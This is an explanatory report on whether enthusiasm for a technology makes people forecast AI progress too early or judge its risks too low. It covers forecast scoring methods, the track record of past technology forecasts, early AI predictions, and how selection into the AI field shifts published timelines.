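# Technology enthusiasm and its effect on AI forecasts and risk judgments

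## What counts as enthusiasm, and when a difference in forecasts is a bias

Technology enthusiasm loosely means liking a technology, expecting a great deal of it, or working on it every day. People who distrust enthusiasts usually claim that enthusiasts expect the technology too soon and judge it safer than it is. These claims matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because officials and investors plan around forecasts from people who build the technology or follow it closely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, found that over five years expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, had moved from the middle of the century towards the near term. Enthusiasm may explain some of that shift if it leads people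 to forecast earlier dates, but if it doesn't, adjusting the forecasts to correct for it would make them less accurate.

### Liking, expectation and involvement

Liking is a favourable feeling towards a technology. Expectation is the belief that the technology will be powerful and arrive soon, whether or not the person welcomes that. Involvement means working on the technology, using it heavily, or having money or a reputation at stake in it.

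An engineer who builds AI tools for hospitals might love the work and think AGI is fifty years away. A researcher who studies how AI systems go wrong might expect AGI within three years and dread it. Both are deeply involved in AI, so anyone who asks whether "enthusiasts" forecast AGI too early has to say which of them counts as an enthusiast.

Real researchers disagree in much the same way. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, all close to the effort to automate AI research. They disagreed about the timing, the risks and even the possibility of AI that keeps improving itself. The same person can also be both hopeful and worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. Of these, 68%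 thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction.

Few researchers measure liking, expectation or involvement directly. Most sort people by job, self-rated expertise, or timelines, which are forecasts of when some AI capability will arrive. Jobs indicate involvement, but they also go with knowledge, so a difference between AI engineers and everyone else could come from either. Self-rated expertise mixes knowledge with confidence. Short timelines are the worst stand-in for testing the first claim, because defining enthusiasts as people who expect AGI soon guarantees the finding that enthusiasts expect AGI soon.

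### Why a gap between groups does not show who is biased

Suppose AI engineers expect some capability in 2032 and economists expect it in 2050. The engineers have a motive to be optimistic, but the 18-year gap between the forecasts doesn't show that they are biased. If the capability arrives in 2033, the engineers were nearly right and the economists' forecast was 17 years too late. If it arrives in 2041, both groups missed by nine years, in opposite directions. If it arrives in 2060, both forecasts were too early. The survey answers are the same in all three cases, so judging whether the engineers are biased requires either the outcome or an experiment that changes people's enthusiasm and nothing else.

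The engineers may know more, or they may have answered a different question. Sarma and colleagues point out that computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be correct. The engineers may also have reasoned sensibly from a lopsided sample of evidence, with many successful demonstrations and few failures. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, distinguish this last case from distorted judgment. People who choose where to look can't be sure what they will find, so selective search pushes beliefs in a given direction much less reliably than distorting the evidence does.

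They define bias as statisticians do, as the average estimate minus the true value, so one bad miss doesn't prove bias. To establish a harmful bias, they argue, a researcher has to show that the estimates are wrong on average, that they are wrong across a broad range of cases, and that the bias reduces accuracy. They think most research on bias fails to show at least one of these.

The requirement about accuracy matters because a biased forecaster can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose one forecaster is always two years early, and another is five years early half the time and five years late the other half. The second has no bias, because the errors cancel, but the first is more useful. Mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance (the spread of the errors around their average), which gives 4 + 0 = 4 for the first forecaster and 0 + 25 = 25 for the second.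 Similarly, a group of enthusiasts could make forecasts that are too early on average and still be more accurate than a less biased group.

The claim about safety is harder to test than the claim about timing. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies comparing experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judged risks more accurately, as had been assumed for decades, or even differently. In the more recent studies, social and demographic differences between the groups confounded the comparison. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, found only one earlier study that had checked both groups against real death rates, and it had 15 experts. Death rates exist for familiar hazards, but there is no record of how often advanced AI ends in catastrophe, so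 for now nobody can check whether a forecaster rates the largest AI risks too low.

### How to score a forecast

Signed error is the forecast date minus the actual date, so a negative number means the forecast was too early. If four people forecast a capability for 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2031, and it arrives in 2026, their signed errors are −7, −4, −2 and +5 years. The forecasts were two years early on average, and the average miss in either direction was 4.5 years. A capability that has not arrived yet has no final signed error, but a forecast of 2019 for something still missing in 2026 is at least seven years early. Leaving it out makes the early forecasters look more accurate than they were.

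Many forecasts are stated as probabilities, which are usually judged by the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. Brier added the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2. Many forecasters now count only the event itself, which halves every score, so scores from different sources are comparable only if they use the same version.

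In an invented example, three people forecast the probability, from 0 to 1, that AI systems will pass each of ten tests by the end of the year. Each person gives the same probability for every test. The systems pass six.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Brier score | Stated probability minus actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 80% | 0.28 | +20 points |
| Doubtful | 30% | 0.33 | −30 points |
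| Undecided | 50% | 0.25 | −10 points |

The enthusiastic forecaster overestimated progress but still scored better than the doubtful one, and neither beat the person who said 50%. A score therefore needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, where lower is better. Forecasting 30% every time, the actual frequency of rain, would have scored 0.42.

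The last column of the table concerns calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true. A calibrated forecaster's 80% forecasts come true eight times in ten, but the keen forecaster's came true six times. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because someone who had said 60% for all ten tests would have been perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.24, without distinguishing the six tests the systems would pass from the four they would fail.

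Other forecasters give a range of years, which can be checked by interval coverage, the share of true dates that fall inside the ranges. If a forecaster holds the ranges with 50% confidence, half of the true dates should fall inside them. Suppose someone gives 50% ranges for twelve capabilities and four arrival dates fall inside. Coverage is 33%, so the ranges are too narrow. The statistics blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) uses the same 33% as its figure for an average person, and recommends drawing a reasonable range first and then widening it. Narrow ranges show overconfidence, which sceptics have too. Any lean towards early dates would show up in the eight misses. The forecaster leaned early if seven of those capabilities arrived after their ranges ended, but was only overconfident if four arrived before their ranges and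 four after.

### Who makes the forecasts, and of what

Studies of forecasting usually compare domain experts, who have professional knowledge of the subject, with superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers that won a US government tournament on world affairs. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project gave the name to its top 2% of forecasters each year and grouped them in teams. A lead due only to luck would have faded the next year, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that theirs did not fade in either of two successive years.

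A Delphi survey is an older method in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before each new one. The rounds tend to bring the answers closer together, but not necessarily closer to the truth, and organisers have often not checked whether they do. The review *Past speculations of the future* found that consulting experts was the main way of forecasting health technologies, and often the only one. It had not yet assessed how accurate the forecasts were.

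Forecasts differ in their targets as much as in who makes them. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems, is a convenient target because anyone can look up the score. AGI is a less convenient one because it is defined and judged in different ways. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that one question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between superforecasters and domain experts, depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists.

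Surveys of researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and its definition has also changed. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom defined it as machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues say it is achieved when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". Their definition is much harder to meet, and even Sarma and colleagues at one point quote the easier one next to dates forecast for the harder one.

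Forecasts can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. They gave 2116 when asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event. The format of the question also mattered. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The researchers assigned the formats at random, so neither enthusiasm nor expertise can explain that gap. A difference of 15 years between two groups who answered differently worded questions may therefore have nothing to do with the groups.

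### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives of old forecasts cover long periods and many technologies, and they allow a reader to compute signed errors, but they are messy. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much. Some were precise enough to check, like one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were vague, like the 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, where it is unclear whether a machine that does well only on IQ tests would count. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, which rules out Brier scores and calibration tests. There was usually no baseline for judging whether the forecasts were easy, and forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check. The main problem is that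 an archive may show that forecasters predicted technologies too early without showing why, because it rarely records whether they liked the technology or had money in it.

Tournaments and scored surveys, such as AI Digest's survey of AI forecasts, avoid much of this problem because everyone answers the same dated questions with stated probabilities, so no group can look good by picking easy ones. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe tournaments as level playing fields that reveal which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics. However, Muehlhauser notes that most Good Judgment Project questions closed within one to six months, and skill at forecasting six months ahead may not carry over to forecasting AGI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the short-run questions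 had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risk. Tournaments also cannot isolate the effect of enthusiasm. Superforecasters and AI researchers differ in training, habits and the people they spend time with as well as in enthusiasm, and any of these could produce a difference in scores.

Experiments can isolate the effect of enthusiasm on judgment. An experimenter gives a random half of the participants a reason to want an outcome, or a favourable description of a technology, and checks whether their forecasts or risk judgments differ from those of the other half. Psychologists study the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge both risk and benefit from one overall good or bad feeling, in this way. Because the treatment was assigned at random, a reliable difference between the groups can be attributed to it, without waiting to see whether the forecasts come true. The results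 are harder to apply to real forecasts. Hahn and Harris object that when people mishandle a few pieces of information in a setting designed to produce mistakes, this does not establish how inaccurate their beliefs are on average, even within the laboratory. Such mistakes are weaker evidence still about the AGI forecast of an engineer with twenty years in the field.

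## What archives of past technology forecasts show

Researchers who check old technology forecasts usually find that between a third and a half came true on time. Most of the misses were developments that came late or never, which fits the complaint that forecasters expect technology too soon. But most archives could not have revealed the opposite mistake of expecting it too late, and hardly any record how the forecaster felt about the technology.

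### How many forecasts came true

One of the most famous lists of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list and found that under half of the forecasts were good and timely. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and about 45 passed by averaging 2 or lower. Satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business got the best ratings, while human hibernation for months at a time, which nobody has achieved as of 2026, got the worst.

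Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their main list. Muehlhauser takes this as their stated confidence in those forecasts. They gave odds as high as five in six to a second list of "less likely" innovations, so he reasons that their confidence in the main list must have been higher. If they assigned 90% to every forecast and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to everything. Muehlhauser calls this extreme overconfidence, though he acknowledges that they also disclaim in the book any attempt to predict particular events.

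Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, interprets the same result more favorably. He thinks past forecasters were overconfident but still had a decent record on questions that weren't obvious. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so there is no baseline for judging either interpretation.

Other collections give similar rates. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that less than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were in progress. The textbook chapter *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* breaks Wise's results into 18 fields. Accuracy ranged from 18% in housing (22 forecasts) to 78% in new materials (18 forecasts), with a median of 45% across fields.

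Karnofsky, who argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, asked the research group Arb to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts. Arb searched 475 files and marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Among predictions at least 30 years ahead, 171 were correct (44%) and 218 incorrect. Another 69 were ambiguous, and the success rate would be 37% if all of them were counted as wrong and 52% if all were counted as right. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens and ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two in the air.

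The share of technology forecasts judged accurate depends heavily on how success is defined. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, checked whether products had found the markets that business forecasters predicted. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*, a 1989 review of his book *Megamistakes*, puts the share of accurate forecasts at about 20%. Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*, a consultant's blog post, says that fewer than one in four came true in an earlier study by Schnaars and Conrad Berenson. Many of the products that failed this test worked, but too few people bought them.

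Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a much easier test than Schnaars and got a much higher score. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them from 0 to 1. A technology counted if anyone in any country had a fully tested system, sold one, or used one experimentally. Half-right forecasts earned partial credit. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for sensing, computing and communication and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Kott and Perconti conclude that long-range forecasting is accurate enough to guide research spending. That may be true of forecasts about what can be built, but their score can't be compared with Schnaars's because he would not have counted a working prototype as a success.

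In Wise's sample, general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to forecast accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field was not related at all. People who predicted that things would stay the same were about as accurate as people who predicted change. This counts against blaming the errors on excitement about technology, because a general habit of expecting too much change should have made the predictions of change less accurate.

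### Whether the errors ran early or late

Every item on Kahn and Wiener's list predicted that something would exist by 2000, so a forecast failed only if the technology came later or not at all. The judges would have counted a technology that arrived in 1970 as a success. The score also leaves out technologies that Kahn and Wiener never thought of. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their own study has the same gap, and they consider it as serious as a wrong forecast because an army can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were too early, but the method could not identify any that were too late.

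To tell whether forecasts were too early or too late, a researcher needs forecasts that name a year and a record of when the event happened. Fye and colleagues (2013) made this comparison in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that forecasters overestimated the waiting time as often as they underestimated it. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was within 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

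Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the method to forecasts of ten years or more about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 37% succeeded. Across all 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, Mullins again found no bias toward dates that were too early or too late. Averaged over all the forecasting methods, the forecast dates were about one year later than the actual dates. The typical miss in either direction was about six years. Mullins subtracts the dates in the opposite order from the signed error described earlier, so the paper's signs are the reverse of those used here.

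Those averages cover only events that had happened, because the others have no date to compare with the forecast. Mullins's counts add up to 236 such events out of the 423. Some of the other 187 concerned things like economic growth, where a wrong forecast isn't early or late. But if a technology was forecast to arrive by 2000 and was still missing in 2018, the forecast was at least 18 years too early, and the averages omit it. The finding that forecasters err equally in both directions therefore applies only to events that happened, and it probably understates how often people expected new technology too soon.

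Nearly all of the expert-panel forecasts come from a 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Only 19 of the 58 predicted events had happened, but those 19 came on average six years earlier than the experts had expected, so the panel would look too cautious to anyone who counted only them. Mullins reports that every forecasting method beat a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time, but the panels succeeded only 17% of the time. The statistical test could detect only methods that did worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method did better.

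The post *Futurism's Track Record* reviews many old predictions and suggests that educated opinion at any given time massively underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility far better but often expect things too soon. This is an impression rather than a count, but it fits the fax machine and the picture telephone, which Schnaars used as examples of failure. The extracts in *Quote dump for Megamistakes* include an executive's 1968 forecast that fax sales would reach 500,000 units within a few years. Sales were nearly 300,000 in 1987. A 1969 study for the telephone company AT&T expected three million picture telephones in the United States by 1985, but AT&T's service had found very few customers by the time Schnaars wrote. Video calls became ordinary about twenty years after 1985, over the internet. The forecast was wrong for AT&T, which had to earn its money back,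 but it was a rather good guide to what people would eventually do with telephones.

### Technologies that outran the forecasts

Computing is the large exception to the pattern of early forecasts. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communication came true, against half or less in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but couldn't explain why from their data. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for some time, so forecasters could extend the trend. Schnaars similarly thought that a market is easier to forecast when change is fast but keeps going in one direction than when it is slow and erratic.

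Schnaars and Carvalho (2004, *Predicting the market evolution of computers*) reviewed what people published about computers between the mid-1940s and 1964. They conclude that experts missed the potential of computers only before 1950. Expectations then soared, and the forecasts held up because sales soared too. If the industry had developed earlier or more slowly, the same forecasts would have looked as wrong as Schnaars's other examples.

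A good forecasting record in a field does not necessarily last. Among the pre-1940 forecasts Wise studied, those about new materials were the most accurate, but Albright found that half or fewer of the 1967 forecasts about materials had come true.

Some forecasts have been far too low. By an often-repeated account, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s to expect about 900,000 mobile subscribers in the United States by 2000. There were more than 100 million. The essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* lists wireless telephones with computers, cars and railways as inventions whose success sometimes surprised even the people who invented and promoted them. Working on a technology evidently doesn't guarantee high expectations for it. According to *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg argues that people who saw the telephone,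 the radio and the laser at the start often could not picture how they would be used.

Solar power is the clearest case, because there are thousands of numerical underestimates. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year, which is about 80% over the decade, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection. The modellers mostly worked on ways to cut carbon emissions and had good reason to welcome cheap solar power, but they still greatly underestimated how fast its cost would fall.

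### The first forecasts about AI

Early AI researchers had a few working programs and no steady trend on which to base forecasts. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first of these programs, predicted in a 1958 paper that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

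| Forecast | Due | What happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | −29 years |
| A computer proves an important new theorem | 1968 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 | −28 years |
| Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not by 2026 | At least −41 years |
| Artificial intelligence substantially solved | 1990s | Still in dispute in 2026 | About −30 years or worse |

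The chess date is fairly certain. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. The Robbins conjecture was an open question in algebra from the 1930s that few people outside the speciality had heard of. If only a famous theorem counts, the forecast was not met until the 2020s, which makes it more than fifty years early. Minsky's forecast is harder to date, but even if the AI systems of 2026 satisfy it, the error is about thirty years. All four forecasts were too early by far more than the six years typical of events in Mullins's sample.

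The leading figures who made these bold statements didn't speak for everyone in the field, though. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people working in or around AI on when machines would reach the level of an adult human. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that 17 of the 63 answers were 20 years or less, 20 were 50 years, and 26 were more than 50. The typical answer therefore fell between 1993 and 2023.

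If adult-level AI had not arrived by 2023, all 37 people who expected it within 50 years were too early. If it arrived in 2026, the 17 with the shortest timelines were at least 33 years too early, the 20 who said 50 years were only three years too early, and the rest may have been about right. The last group's answer, "more than 50 years", has no upper limit, so nobody could show that they expected it too late.

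Sotala compared Michie's poll with a database of published AI predictions and found the published predictions noticeably more optimistic, which he treats as a single suggestive data point. Simon, Newell, Minsky and the people Michie polled were all involved in AI, but their forecasts ranged from ten years to more than fifty, so involvement alone can't explain the early dates.

### Why the archives say little about enthusiasts

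Schnaars came closest to blaming enthusiasm directly. He advised forecasters to avoid "falling in love with the underlying technology", and he and Berenson thought that many forecasts failed because the forecasters were enamoured of the technology or swayed by the spirit of the times. Their evidence was that the failed forecasts sounded enthusiastic, as many did. A 1969 article in AT&T's laboratory magazine said that many of the staff expected the picture telephone to benefit mankind as much as the telephone had. Its authors had a stake in the product and evidently liked it, and the forecast was wrong.

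People who sold computers sounded as enthusiastic as AT&T's engineers and had as much to gain. Thomas Watson of IBM said in 1968 that there didn't seem to be any real limit to the growth of the computer industry, and Robert Noyce of Intel said in 1973 that the potential applications of microcomputers were almost unlimited. Both turned out to be right, and Schnaars himself noticed that perpetual boasting had proved to be accurate forecasting in the computer industry. If enthusiastic people made both the accurate and the inaccurate forecasts, their enthusiasm doesn't explain the difference. To show that enthusiasm made the forecasts worse, he would have needed forecasts of the same markets by people who were indifferent to them.

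The science fiction writers raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. All three thought a great deal about future technology and wrote about it for a living. On the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Clarke got 14 of 24 right, Asimov 10 of 21 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Something other than interest in the future must explain a gap that large. Most of their predictions also had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. These assigned dates are good enough for estimating a rough hit rate, but not for working out how many years too early an author was.

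Whether a vaguely worded forecast counts as correct depends partly on who grades it. Albright's judges differed greatly over how many of the 100 innovations had happened. They agreed about satellite broadcasts but not about items like new techniques for keeping physically fit. Gordon and Helmer's panel forecast that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, and Mullins's team was unsure what the panel meant, since the bazooka dates from 1942. The computer pioneer John Mauchly predicted in 1962 that businessmen of the 1980s would carry personal computers in their pockets. Schnaars called this amazingly accurate, citing portable and laptop computers, although these don't fit in a pocket.

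Graders who use the same rules can still disagree. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model regrade one Asimov article by Arb's rules. The model found ten of the predictions Arb had found and gave seven of them the same score. A reader of Karnofsky's post objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. The first satellite went up eight years later and the first person twelve years later, so the objection seems reasonable.

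Forecasters can grade their own predictions much more favorably than outside reviewers do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86% of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 were correct or essentially correct. Karnofsky cites an outside review that found about as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true. A second review, of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, found almost three times as many false as true. Kurzweil is one of the few forecasters in these archives who is plainly an enthusiast, in the sense of expecting a great deal, and his twenty-year forecasts were too early. But he is only one person, and he became famous partly because his forecasts were extreme.

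Collections of famous quotations are weak evidence of how accurate forecasters were, because people mostly repeat the embarrassing forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away, and people still cite the quotation as proof of early hype. Minsky maintained that the magazine had misquoted him. Quotations from sceptics have the same problem. Ken Olsen, who ran the computer maker DEC, is remembered for doubting that anyone would want a computer at home. By most accounts he was talking about a central computer that would run the house.

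Karnofsky avoided this problem by choosing writers who were famous for their fiction, and Arb then collected the predictions it could find in their non-fiction. Even a search this careful covers only people who wrote their predictions down. Someone who expected little from technology in 1967 had little reason to publish a list of a hundred innovations they thought wouldn't happen.

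## Who enters a field and who publishes forecasts

Collections of AI forecasts miss many of the people who expected little progress. Most of the forecasters in them chose to work on AI, and people who think AI will succeed are more likely to make that choice. This selection effect can make the average forecast too early even if nobody in the sample reasons badly.

### How sorting moves an average

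If a large group of students were asked when machines will match people at most kinds of work, their guesses would vary, partly because some know more than others and partly because of influences such as general optimism or the history books they happen to have read. Students who expected this within their careers would be more likely to go into AI than students who expected it in 2100. Once in the field, they would publish papers, give interviews and receive survey invitations, so they would supply most of the forecasts. The average published forecast would then be earlier than the whole group's average guess, even though nobody had changed their mind.

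The size of the shift is easy to calculate if the guesses follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and only people whose guess falls before some year c join the field. The mean guess within the field is then

E = m − s × φ(a) / Φ(a), where a = (c − m) / s.

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a, which is also the share of people who join. Suppose the guesses have a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 20 years, and only the people with the earlier half of the guesses join. The cutoff equals the mean, so a = 0, φ(a) = 0.399 and Φ(a) = 0.5. The shift is 20 × 0.399 / 0.5, or about 16 years, so the average guess is about 2044 in the field and about 2076 among the people who stayed out.

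A stricter cutoff shifts the field's average more. If only people who expect success before 2040 join, about one in six, the field averages 2029 and everyone else 2066, so the small group that joined is much further from the overall average than the rest. The shift is also proportional to the spread of expectations. With a standard deviation of 5 years, the earlier half would average only four years before the whole group. In reality, people also go into AI for the salary or the mathematics, which loosens the link between expectations and entry and makes the shift smaller.

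Sorting people into fields doesn't by itself bias the overall average, as *Selection bias from optimistic experts* points out. If everyone's forecast counted once, the 2044 and 2076 forecasts would still average 2060. The average moves only because some groups make more forecasts than others. AI Impacts, the research project on the future of AI that published the article, found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers. If the half who joined the field in the example supply 80% of the forecasts, the published average is about 2050.

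Whether the field's 2044 forecast is a mistake depends on why the guesses differed. If everyone had the same information and differed only in temperament, the errors would tend to cancel across the whole group. The best estimate would then be 2060, and the field would be 16 years too early. But if the earlier half had seen promising results that the others hadn't, 2044 is the better-informed answer, and averaging in the outsiders makes the forecast worse. The gap could also have both causes. If knowledge accounts for four of the 16 years, the other 12 are bias. AI Impacts uses a similar standard when it compares experts with random people who became well informed. Nobody has run that comparison, which would require training randomly chosen people as AI researchers.

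### Public predictions of human-level AI

The best-known evidence for this effect comes from public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. AI Impacts converted each prediction into the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares four groups and gives their medians for statements made since 2000.

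| Group | Statements | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The groups' forecasts fall in roughly the order the selection model predicts. People who chose to work on AGI expected it 18 years sooner than people in the rest of AI, who expected it 50 years sooner than people outside the field. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, adds that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. The overall median of 2042 therefore depends a good deal on the mix of people in the collection, and Grace estimates that changing the proportions of AGI and other AI researchers could move it by around two decades.

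AI Impacts concludes that predictions from these groups are probably too early by "roughly decades". It reasons that several plausible causes would push AGI researchers towards early dates and few would push them towards later ones, so the selection bias is probably no larger than the gaps between groups. Those gaps are about two decades between AGI and AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

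The second of those limits rests on only six people in the "others" group, so the median is the midpoint between the third and fourth answers, and one different answer could move it a long way. The grouping was also rough. Grace says a colleague sorted the predictors mostly from personal knowledge and some online searching, and probably knew some of the dates already. People who sounded confident about futuristic technology may have been more likely to be classed as "futurists", which would make that group's early dates partly a result of the sorting. The statements also span at least 12 years, so the medians mix predictions from quite different stages of AI research.

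A different survey, by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives less support for a gap between fields. AI Impacts notes that people in computer science and people in other parts of academia held fairly similar views in the results, though it had not looked into this in detail. If the gap is wide among people who volunteer predictions but narrow among people who answer a questionnaire, that would suggest that much of it comes from who volunteers predictions.

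### Four groups and one question

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of these problems by asking four groups the same question between late 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, using their easier definition, which covers most human professions rather than every task. One group had attended AGI conferences in Oxford, and Müller and Bostrom describe its members as committed to general intelligence as a research goal. Another had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where participants were often critical of claims about easy progress. The other two were members of a Greek association of AI researchers and the 100 most-cited AI authors.

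| Group | Replies | Median year, 10% | Median year, 50% | Median year, 90% | Mean year, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |

The AGI group again gave the earliest median date for a 50% chance of HLMI, but only by eight to ten years, about half the gap in the MIRI collection. The four groups' median dates for a 10% chance lie within four years of each other. The mean dates for a 50% chance, which a few very late answers can push back, show no gap between the AGI group and the most-cited authors. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30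 years of HLMI was 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most-cited authors.

The combined median for all 170 replies was 2040, the same as for the AGI group alone. That group made up a fifth of the people invited but sent 42% of the replies, so its weight in the combined result was about twice its share of the invitations.

Earlier polls that Müller and Bostrom collected show how much forecasts can depend on who is asked. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research, the organisers asked participants to vote on the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 were for more than 50 years away and 50 were for never. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference put a 50% chance on AI doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The two polls asked different questions, but the wording seems unlikely to explain the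 whole difference.

### Why AGI researchers might expect AGI sooner

Grace lists three explanations for the gap in the MIRI predictions, and AI Impacts adds wishful thinking as another.

- AGI researchers may have better information. They are close to the work and could see progress before other people hear of it.
- Selection may have brought people with short timelines into the subfield.
- They may be committing the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own project will take. Someone who is trying to build AGI and thinks the project will go quickly will also expect AGI soon.
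- They may want AGI and let the wish influence the date.

Grace finds it hard to imagine that selection causes none of the gap, but it could cause two years of it or eighteen. The amount matters because expertise is a reason to trust AGI researchers more than others, while the other explanations are reasons to trust their dates less.

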